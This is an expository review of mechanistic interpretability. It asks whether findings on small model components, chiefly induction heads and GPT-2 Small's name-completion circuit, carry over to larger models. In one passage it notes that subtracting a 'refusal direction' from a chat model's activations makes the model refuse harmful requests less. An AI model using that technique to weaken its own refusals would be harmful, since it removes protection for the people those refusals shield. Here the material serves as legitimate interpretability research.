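# Whether Interpretability Findings on Small Model Components Carry Over to Larger Models

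## What is studied inside a model, and what it means for a finding to carry over

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its output by examining the computation inside it. This research is needed because developers do not write that computation themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, and nobody writes down the resulting procedure.

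Researchers who want to recover that procedure usually start with something small, either one part of a model or a whole model that is tiny by current standards. GPT-2 Small, a widely studied language model from 2019, has 117 million weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has about 3,500 times as many. Whether a finding from the small model holds in the large one depends a good deal on what "hold" means.

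### One sentence through a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. Given a text, a transformer assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model, uses the example "The Colosseum is in the city of". A competent model continues it with "Rome".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four. The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. From then on, each position in the text has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each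 layer reads from it and adds to it. The vector is a few hundred numbers long in small models and can be tens of thousands long in large ones.

A layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information between positions. The last word of the example, "of", carries no information about Rome, so some head has to fetch it from further back, for instance from the final fragment of "Colosseum". At position i, a head adds this to the residual stream:

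Σⱼ A(i, j) · W · x(j)

Here x(j) is the residual stream at position j. A(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. These shares depend on the text and determine where the head copies information from. For each i they sum to one, and positions after i get none. W is a fixed matrix, belonging to the head, that determines what information the head copies. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and their contributions add up.

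The other part of the layer is the MLP, which processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

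*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reviews earlier work that suggests a rough division of labour in recalling facts like the location of the Colosseum. MLP layers from the middle of the model onwards supply the stored fact, and attention heads carry information about the subject to the end of the sentence. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities, with "Rome" getting the highest. To generate longer text, the software appends the new token and runs the whole model again.

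### Features, circuits and the tools for testing them

A component is a part of a model that can be studied separately, such as a head or a neuron. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this is a car". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that features correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations, and that weights connect features into circuits, which carry out identifiable tasks. One circuit it describes, in an image-recognition model, detects cars by detecting windows above wheels.

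*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a language example invented for teaching. One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron that responds to the two words together raises the score of "Prize".

Researchers can test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means switching it off, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average value. If the probability of "Rome" falls when they ablate a head, the head did something useful, but they do not yet know what. The activations on this prompt also carry the information that the text is in English and states a location, and damaging any of this information could make the model answer incorrectly.

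Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, say "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, "The Colosseum is in", and overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried the information about the landmark. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, copying the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" is enough to change the answer to "Paris".

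The result of copying activations between prompts depends on the direction of copying. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, copying the neuron's activation from the real phrase into a prompt of random words restores "Prize". Copying the head's output does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. But copying either one from the random words into the real phrase stops the model from predicting "Prize". The first experiment finds which components are sufficient for the behaviour and the second finds which are necessary, so a researcher who runs only one can miss half of a two-part circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching supports conclusions only about the kind of prompts used.

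A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, for example whether a sentence mentions a building in Italy. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, it does not show that the model uses it.

A steering vector, by contrast, changes what the model does. It is a direction that the researcher adds to or subtracts from the activations while the model runs. Chat models, for instance, have a direction on which their refusal of harmful requests depends, and subtracting it makes them refuse less. Changing a few neurons is sometimes enough to change the output. In an example from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), forcing three neurons of Llama-3.1-8B to a high value makes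 the model complete "The truth is the" with "lie".

### Why researchers start small

Part of the reason is money, since each patch requires a fresh run of the model and a thorough search requires a patch for every component. Pythia-160M, a small model built for research, has 144 heads to test, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024, and each run costs far more. Just loading a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of graphics-card memory, spread over several machines. Faster methods exist, but they only approximate the results of patching.

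Access is a further obstacle. Ablation and patching require a model's weights, and the companies with the strongest models keep theirs secret. This only partly explains the focus on small models, since capable open models have been available for years. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. They attributed this to engineering barriers as well as a lack of good models, and built a shared service that runs experiments on large open models remotely. Their count stops in 2024, and the service has since made such work easier. Lincroft and colleagues use it to give complete beginners access to large models.

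The best scientific reason to study small components is that claims about them can be checked. Olah and colleagues observe that for a small enough circuit, statements about its behaviour become questions of mathematics. They tested their account of the curve-detecting neurons in an image model by building replacements with all the weights set by hand, and these behaved much like the originals. Sharkey and colleagues cite a proof of bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer. The proof took great effort even at that size, and nobody can produce one for a frontier model.

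Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, whereas GPT-3 had 96 layers. They hoped to find patterns that would reappear in larger models.

### Why small models may mislead

A small model is a good stand-in for a larger one only in what the two share. Some abilities appear only in large models (how abruptly is disputed), so small models have no mechanism for them that researchers could study. Even when both models can do a task, they may do it differently. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 Small but cautions that this model may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data.

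The choice of tasks also introduces bias. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, which makes the general problem look easier than it is.

A model with more parts can also divide a task among them in more ways. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over a task when a researcher disables the head that normally performs it. Ablating an important head then makes it look less important than it is. Many researchers expect this redundancy to increase with model size.

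Venkatesh disputes that size is the deciding factor. To destroy 80% of a model's accuracy on a set of simple facts, Venkatesh had to ablate 50 heads in Pythia-1.4B but only one in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model of about the same size. In the Qwen models, groups of heads share some components, so one ablation disrupts six heads at once, and that design alone explains some of the gap. The two families also had different training data, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The comparison shows that it is risky to attribute every difference between a small model and a large one to size, since the two usually differ in design and training as well. It does not establish that the Qwen design makes large models easy to interpret.

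### Five things that could carry over

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) uses the term "external validity across scale" for the requirement that an effect measured in a scaled-down stand-in be the same in the model of interest. This is too broad for interpretability, because a researcher might hope to find at least five different things again in the larger model.

1. The same component. The larger model contains a part with the same recognisable behaviour, such as a head that attends to the preceding token.
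2. The same algorithm. The larger model goes through the same steps, although different components, or many more of them, carry the steps out.
3. The research method. A technique developed on small models still gives correct answers on large ones, at a price someone can pay.
4. A general idea about how networks work. An example is the claim that features are directions, or the superposition hypothesis, on which a model represents more features than it has dimensions.
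5. Practical usefulness for safety. The finding or the method helps people to detect, predict or prevent unwanted behaviour in the models they actually deploy.

If a finding carries over to another model in one respect, that is weak evidence that it carries over in others. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what it means for two models to have "the same" circuit, since an attention head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Trott followed heads that attend to the preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine training runs of each. The heads appeared at nearly the same point in every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, and a little earlier in the larger models. Their location in the model varied much more.

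This is good evidence that a kind of component recurs over a modest range of sizes. But Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to the output, so two models could both have such heads and use them in different algorithms.

Models that behave the same way may not use the same algorithm. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares models of about a billion weights from several families and reports that they reach the same capability through different mechanisms. The paper likens this to eyes, since vertebrates, octopuses and insects all see but use different proteins. The models are all about the same size, so mechanisms can differ even without a change in scale.

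A finding can fail to carry over even within a single model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports seven pairs of task variants for which the circuit found on either variant failed on the other. In some pairs, the only change was replacing people's names with letter labels. A circuit that fails in a larger model may therefore have been too narrow from the start.

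The opposite can also happen, where the algorithm carries over but the component does not. A large model might complete "Nobel Peace" by the same two steps as the toy circuit, but with the copying spread over a dozen heads. Whether researchers reported that the finding carried over would then depend on whether they were looking for the single head or the two steps.

Methods carry over more easily than findings. Patching, for example, returns a result on any transformer whose weights are available, whether or not it resembles the small model. The method can therefore carry over even when everything it revealed in the small model applies only to that model. A finding can also hold in a large model where the method that produced it would take too many resources to confirm it.

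General ideas are the most likely to carry over to larger models, I think partly because they imply so little about any particular model. Even if features are directions in every network, an engineer might still be unable to find the direction for deception in the model they are about to release.

Usefulness is the loosest standard of all, because a method can be useful while providing very little understanding. Sharkey and colleagues note that a crude detector that flags both recognising deception and engaging in it would still help catch models that deceive, even though it cannot tell the two apart. It is also common for a method to succeed in the laboratory and fail in deployment. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes such failures to evidence that bears on a different question from the one the claim implied.

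Olah and colleagues recognized early on that the way researchers should study models depends on whether the same features and circuits form in all of them. If they did, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and circuits. Otherwise, the field would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and researchers must learn others afresh.

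Some researchers aim to reverse-engineer models completely, which Barez and colleagues list as "ambitious" interpretability. They believe the field will learn to explain large models by first explaining small models and components thoroughly. Researchers who favour pragmatic interpretability think the field should choose its work by measured progress on current safety tasks and use the simplest method that works.

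## Induction heads, from two-layer models to large ones

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If token B came right after token A earlier in a text, and A appears again, the head raises the score of B as the next token. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in 2021, in two-layer models without MLPs. They had already seen similar heads in large models, and thought these heads were a "central driver" of in-context learning in models of every size. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern or a task from its input without changing its weights.

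Later work confirmed that larger models have induction heads. Research several years after that found that larger models depend on these heads to a different degree than small models do.

### How two heads continue a pattern

Suppose a story contains "Mrs Dursley" and the text has now reached "Mrs" again. The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into several tokens, the first of which is "D". Two attention heads in different layers are enough to predict that "D" comes next.

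1. At the position of "D", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before and copies information about it into the residual stream. The vector at "D" now also records that "Mrs" came before. Researchers call this a previous-token head.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head compares the current token with these records at all earlier positions. The record at "D" matches, so the head attends there.
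3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the score of "D".

Once "D" is in the text, the same two heads supply the next fragment, and so can repeat a whole passage. The rule works for any A and B. Elhage and colleagues tested it on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

The rule also produces predictable mistakes. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Potter" first appears after "Mrs" has twice preceded "Dursley". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracks a model's predictions on this passage during training. Around the time its induction heads formed, the model became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter", because it now predicted another "D" after "Mrs".

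### Why one layer is not enough

A head's attention shares come from a score for each pair of positions:

s(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ · M · x(j)

Here x is the residual stream, as before, and M is a second fixed matrix belonging to the head. In the first layer, x(j) contains only the token at j and possibly its position. The score between "Mrs" and an earlier "D" is therefore the same whether or not that "D" followed an earlier "Mrs". A one-layer model can learn that "D" often follows "Mrs" in general, and copy an earlier "D" for that reason. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads do a good deal of this copying, but they cannot use what followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

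A previous-token head in the first layer removes the obstacle. Write e(j) for the vector of the token at j, and W for the matrix that determines what the previous-token head copies. After the first layer, x(j) is roughly e(j) + W · e(j − 1), so the score in the second layer gains a new term:

e(i)ᵀ · M · W · e(j − 1)

If the product M · W gives each token a high score when paired with itself, this term is large wherever the token before j matches the current token. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the matrices of a trained two-layer model and found that the product strongly tends to match tokens with themselves. They also found that only one first-layer head fed significantly into the induction heads. They could therefore identify this model's algorithm from its weights, as well as observe the heads behaving as if they followed it.

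### The jump during training

Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 models, including one- to six-layer models with and without MLPs and a "full-scale" series ranging from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer induction heads from the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined the heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and must raise that token's score. This definition makes the heads easy to find in a model of any size, but heads that use different algorithms can meet it. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 also forms induction heads in another way. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current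 token and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning through the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Its score compares the average loss on the 50th token of a text with that on the 500th. If the model uses the earlier text well, the 500th token should be easier to predict than the 50th.

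In every model with more than one layer, the gap in loss between token positions 50 and 500 widened suddenly during training. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models didn't form induction heads, and their gap didn't widen suddenly.

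Two experiments tested whether the heads caused the jump. In the first, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix information about the preceding token directly into its attention scores, which made the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier. In the second, they ablated heads one at a time and found that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models appeared to come from the induction heads.

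"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its full-scale models. It also uses only 14 or 15 snapshots of each one's training, so finding that induction heads formed around the time in-context learning improved is weaker evidence of a link. The paper describes its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as correlational, and it offers a plausible alternative explanation. In-context learning might jump when a model learns to combine heads across layers in general. A large model has room for many such combinations, and induction could be a minor one.

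Olsson and colleagues found some suggestive heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. One copied random sequences, as the definition requires, but also attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled a made-up labelling task in which, for instance, a month followed by an animal gets the label 0. They proposed that such heads follow a looser version of the same rule, matching things that resemble A and predicting something that resembles B. If so, a single mechanism might explain both copying and more complex behaviour.

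One result is hard to reconcile with that proposal. After the jump, the score was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion weights. Large models are far better at learning tasks from examples, so the score is probably measuring something else. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, which the score leaves out because it compares tokens 50 and 500.

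### Same time, different place

The finding that induction heads recur across models has held up well. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) scores the best induction head in each of eight small open models by how much of its attention goes to the right token. The scores range from 0.87 to 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence between components in different models to clarify what it means to call these "the same" head. The components may perform the same function, form at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to the same kinds of other components, or occupy a similar region of weight or activation space. Trott considers only shared function strictly necessary and treats the others as strengthening the case. Based on earlier research, Trott attributes the first four correspondences to induction heads.

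Trott tracked previous-token heads, the first half of this circuit, through the training of Pythia models. At 16 points in training, Trott measured each head's average attention to the preceding token in sentences from ten English stories. A single curve fitted to the strongest head from each of the 36 training runs accounts for 95% of the variation. The average correlation between the trajectories of two runs is 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the attention starts rising a little earlier, rises more steeply and reaches a higher peak.

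The depth of the previous-token head, by contrast, varied even between runs of the 14-million-parameter model that differed only in random seed. The head formed in the third layer in some runs and in the fourth in others. Across model sizes, it tended only loosely towards the middle layers. A researcher who finds a previous-token head in a small model can therefore predict quite well when one will form in a larger Pythia model, but will have to search the layers to find it.

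Changing the design of the attention layers also changes where the heads appear. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a small model that compresses the information its attention heads read. Previous-token heads appear in layers 1 to 5 and induction heads come later, as the two-step account predicts. But all five induction heads are in layer 12, whereas in ordinary transformers they are usually spread over several layers.

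The circuit also becomes harder to isolate as models grow. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M some heads become better at induction as others become worse, whereas in Pythia-14M they mostly change in the same direction. *Reading Without a Reader* finds that even in a model with 70 million weights, ablating the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head damages copying about as much as ablating the head, or more. Size is not the only factor, since Venkatesh had to ablate 22 to 28 heads to break induction in the two larger Pythia models but only two to six in Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion weights.

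### Whether large models need them to learn from examples

By "in-context learning", most people mean few-shot learning, where the prompt gives a few worked examples, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing", and the model has to answer a new case, "Egypt". The model can't produce "Cairo" by copying, because the word isn't in the prompt.

There is some evidence that induction heads matter for in-context learning even in fairly large models. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the model saw ten four-letter sequences, labelled "Foo" if they alternated (X H X H) and "Bar" if they were random, and then had to label another. Llama scored 91.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Its score fell to 59.7% when the researchers ablated the top 1% of induction heads, but only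 to 85.9% when they ablated random heads from the same layers. Blocking only the induction heads' attention to the tokens that induction would pick out lowered the score nearly as much, to 65.3%, which is good evidence that Llama relied on these heads for pattern matching.

But another kind of head was also a candidate for this role. Two research groups had independently found that certain heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital", which they called a function vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion weights.

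They gave every head two scores. The induction score is the share of the head's attention that goes to the right token on repeated random sequences. For the function-vector score, they averaged the head's output over proper few-shot prompts for a task, patched that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models the two groups did not overlap, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15%. The scores were still correlated, since function-vector heads in most models ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. An experiment that ablates the top induction heads is therefore likely to ablate some function-vector heads too, especially if it ablates many heads.

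Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads by replacing each of those heads' outputs with its average. They ran the experiment twice, measuring accuracy on 19 tasks with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. None of these tasks were among the 26 they had used to find the function-vector heads.

The first version of the experiment removed the heads with the highest scores. Ablating function-vector heads did the most harm, but ablating induction heads still did more harm than ablating random ones. The second version spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when ablating induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, with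 70 million weights, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

The result was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares loss at tokens 50 and 500. In models above 345 million weights, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads, although the difference shrank with size. So the 2022 measurements may well have been accurate, but it was a mistake to equate the improvement in loss over a long text with the ability to learn a task from examples.

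I find this mostly convincing, with two reservations. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their causal effect on few-shot answers and induction heads for where they attend on random tokens. I would therefore expect the function-vector heads to matter more in a few-shot test. Also, sparing the best function-vector heads spares some heads that do a fair amount of induction. The experiment shows that large models can do without the heads that perform induction and little else, but it doesn't show how much matching contributes inside heads that serve as both induction and function-vector heads.

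The second reservation may help explain the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova, who did not separate the two kinds of head. The tasks probably matter as well. "Foo" and "Bar" appear repeatedly in the prompt, so a head can solve the task by finding a similar example and copying its label, but this does not work for "Cairo".

### What induction heads do in larger models

Verbatim copying still depends on induction heads in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) ablated these heads in four models of this size. The models could no longer reliably copy nonsense sequences, but they could still translate lists of words. With 32 of the heads ablated, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat verbatim. When asked to copy Python code, the ablated Llama-3-8B replaced a loop with a shorter, equivalent expression.

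The abilities that survived depended on a second set of heads, which attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy its meaning as a unit. Ablating these heads damages translation, synonyms and antonyms but doesn't affect copying nonsense. The results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear-cut. Feucht and colleagues found little overlap between the best heads of each kind, which is evidence against a single fuzzy rule covering both. Olsson and colleagues' translating head, which also copied random tokens, may have been an unusual case.

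Induction heads could still be important as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw them appear around step 1,000 of 143,000, whereas function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same order in models with 3 billion weights. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suggested that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one.

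Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a version of this idea by training two models with a billion weights each on the same text. For one model, they left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, about 32% of the total, so it received little training signal for copying. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, and only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on induction, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying.

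On 34 few-shot tasks of the "Cairo" kind, the two models scored nearly the same, at 19.5% and 20.6%. When the correct answer never appeared among the examples, the model with little copying scored 22.1% and the other scored 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed in the model with little copying. Few-shot learning therefore does not require the sudden appearance of strong induction heads, at least at this size. Some induction survived, so the experiment does not rule out a smaller contribution from it. Both models were also too weak for harder kinds of few-shot learning. A check at 2.8 billion weights gave similar results.

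The induction head itself is what carried over most clearly from two-layer models. Heads with the same behaviour form early in training in models of very different sizes, and Yin and Steinhardt found that induction scores are about as high in large models as in small ones. The two-step algorithm probably carried over in outline, although researchers have confirmed it from the weights only in small models, and GPT-2 appears to use a variant. The heads' role in verbatim copying also carried over, but their importance for in-context learning in general did not, because larger models rely on other heads for much of it.

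Finding this required ablating induction heads in the larger models and comparing them with a rival component. Measuring the induction heads alone would not have revealed it, because they looked the same at every size. The direct ablations of induction heads described here stop at 20 billion weights, so any claim about their importance in today's largest models is an extrapolation.

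## The circuit for completing a sentence with the right name

An induction head and the previous-token head that feeds it form a very small circuit. GPT-2 Small uses a much larger one to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". As far as they knew, nobody had tried to reverse-engineer so large a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish. Their circuit has since become a standard test case, so it is useful for studying how much of a circuit carries over to other models.

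### How GPT-2 Small arrives at "Mary"

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues then worked backwards from the output using path patching, a version of activation patching that follows one route at a time. Ordinary patching of a head can affect all later heads. Path patching holds the other heads at their original values, so the change reaches only a chosen destination. They first looked for heads that directly affect the final scores, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. From this search they concluded that the circuit works in three steps.

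1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before. Some attend straight to the first "John". Others are induction heads, which attend to the token after it.
2. At the last word, "to", four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for subject) fetch this information from the second "John". They write a signal that steers later heads away from that name.
3. Three "name mover" heads, also at the last word, attend to names earlier in the sentence and raise the score of whichever name they attend to. Because of the signal from step 2, this is mostly "Mary".

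The signal in step 2 has two parts, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the S-inhibition heads' output from altered sentences. The results fit a simple sum fairly well, with an average error of 7% of the original gap:

gap ≈ 2.31 · p + 0.99 · t

Here p is 1 if the signal gives the right position and −1 if it gives Mary's, and t is 1 if the signal carries the right name, 0 if it carries an unrelated name and −1 if it carries "Mary". Position therefore affects the result more than twice as much as the name does. With both parts reversed, the model's output favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

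The complete circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Besides the heads in the three steps, it includes previous-token heads that feed the induction heads, and "negative name movers", which lower the scores of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues were surprised that ablating all three name movers shrank the gap by only 5%. Other heads took over the copying, and eight of these "backup name movers" make up the circuit's last class.

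The circuit includes only attention heads. The model could still do the task after losing any single MLP except the first, but not after losing all the later MLPs together. Wang and colleagues did not explain what role the MLPs play.

### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their account against three criteria. The first, faithfulness, is whether the circuit can do the task alone. They ablated every head outside the circuit by replacing the head's output with its average over sentences that named three different people. The circuit kept 87% of the original gap.

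Faithfulness is a weak test when a model has backups. A smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one. The second test, completeness, therefore asks whether the circuit and the whole model still match after both lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, this difference should be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average gap between the two names' scores, C is the circuit, and M is the model. Wang and colleagues couldn't test every set of heads K, so they sampled. The circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found differences between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. Heads outside the circuit evidently matter a great deal under some conditions.

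The third test, minimality, checks whether each head is needed. For every head, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads such that, after removing those, removing the head as well changed the gap by at least 1% of its original size. This threshold is low, and some heads barely meet it.

They also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model suppresses whichever name appears twice, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while inserting the same sentence about John did not raise it. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

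### Repairing a different task in a larger model

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, studied whether different tasks share circuit components in GPT-2 Medium, which is about three times the size of GPT-2 Small. They traced the circuit for names again and found all the same kinds of head, but the negative name movers behaved differently. In GPT-2 Small, these heads attend to all the names, so they also lower the right answer's score. The one active negative name mover in GPT-2 Medium attends only to the second "John" and lowers only the score of "John". It had the largest direct effect on the answer of any head.

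Merullo and colleagues then studied a task about colours. After one solved example, the prompt lists three objects, for example a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time.

The two tasks shared most of their important heads, 25 out of a combined 32. They differed mainly in the middle step. In the colour task, the name movers (here copying colours) depended on heads that carry information about which object the question mentions. The inhibition heads were also active, but they spread their attention over all three colours, so their signal did not distinguish the wrong colours from the right one.

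Merullo and colleagues based a repair on the circuit for names. They forced the three inhibition heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative head raised it to 78.1%.

The inhibition heads provide the better test of the theory. The negative head lowers whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers was bound to help. Inhibition heads work mainly through the movers, and pointing them at the wrong colours made the movers pay less attention to those colours, as expected from the circuit for names. This result is stronger evidence than a matching list of heads because the prediction could easily have failed. The intervention is not a practical repair, since the researchers had to know which colours were wrong before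 they could point the heads at them.

### The same steps with different heads

GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium are closely related, and both studies examined only finished models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed four tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. One was the task with names. The others were choosing "he" or "she" for a person already mentioned, making a verb agree with its subject, and giving a war an end year later than its start year. For each snapshot of each model, they used an automatic method to estimate the importance of every connection and search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

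Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens regardless of model size, at about the time each model learned the task. Individual heads did not always remain name movers. One head in Pythia-160M became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but other heads took its place and the model's performance held steady.

Tigges and colleagues examined each step of the circuit for names to find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. For each step, they ablated the heads that should drive it and divided the effect by that of ablating every head that could influence it. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, this share stayed stable for the rest of training, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. Unlike the larger models, Pythia-160M had no heads that attend directly to the first "John". Heads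 that lower the scores of repeated names helped with the task, as in GPT-2 Medium.

In these models, the algorithm broadly carried over, even though individual heads changed function during a single training run. Shares of 50 to 70% mean that the models may also use computation that the three steps do not describe. Tigges and colleagues traced the algorithm only for the task with names, so the evidence on the other three tasks is about the circuits' parts and sizes.

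The task does not require a model to use this procedure. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer with two heads that solves a symbolic version perfectly. The recurrence of the longer procedure in models trained on ordinary text is therefore informative. But all the Pythia models share a design and a training set, so the finding may not extend beyond them.

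### Whether circuits grow with the model

Circuits in the larger Pythia models had more components. Tigges and colleagues averaged the number over training and found that its correlation with model size was 0.9 for years, 0.72 for names and verbs, and 0.6 for pronouns. If this growth continued, a circuit in a frontier model might be too large for anyone to follow.

How much the circuit appears to grow with model size depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small and in Gemma-2 2B, which is more than ten times as large. An earlier version of the method found an average of 205 components in GPT-2 Small and 688 in Gemma, counting a head once for each position where it acts. A refined version, which drops components that did not affect where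 the heads attended, found 85 and 87. The number of connections still differed, at 154 and 215. These traces do not follow what caused the MLPs' outputs, so they may miss some of the growth.

Circuits for simpler behaviour may hardly grow with model size. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) counts 3 to 11 heads in the induction circuits of five models, ranging from one with 124 million weights to one that uses about a billion weights at a time. The count does not rise steadily with model size. Circuits can also differ between models of the same size. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) searched for the smallest set of heads at the last word that could control the choice of name. It found three heads in GPT-2 Small but two in each of five models of the same size that another group had trained.

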